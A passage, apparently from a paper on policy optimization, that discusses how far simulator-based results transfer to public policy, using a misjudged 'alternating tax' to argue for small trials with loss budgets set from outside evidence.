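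These results apply only partly to public policy. The main analysis assumes that the simulator was exactly right about the past and became wrong only because conditions changed, whereas the alternating-tax simulator was wrong from the start. The analysis also assumes that treating one unit doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful for workers in the same labour market.

The operator also starts by applying the simulator's best rule everywhere. A government that did this with the alternating tax would lose 14,500 per worker over two years before learning anything from an experiment. It should instead keep the status quo rule for most people and try the optimized rule on a sample. Officials can't use the simulator to set a loss budget for that trial, because it predicts that the alternating tax will raise revenue. They need to estimate the worst plausible loss from outside evidence. If workers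 might move half their pay, a trial with 1,000 of them would put 14.5 million at risk.
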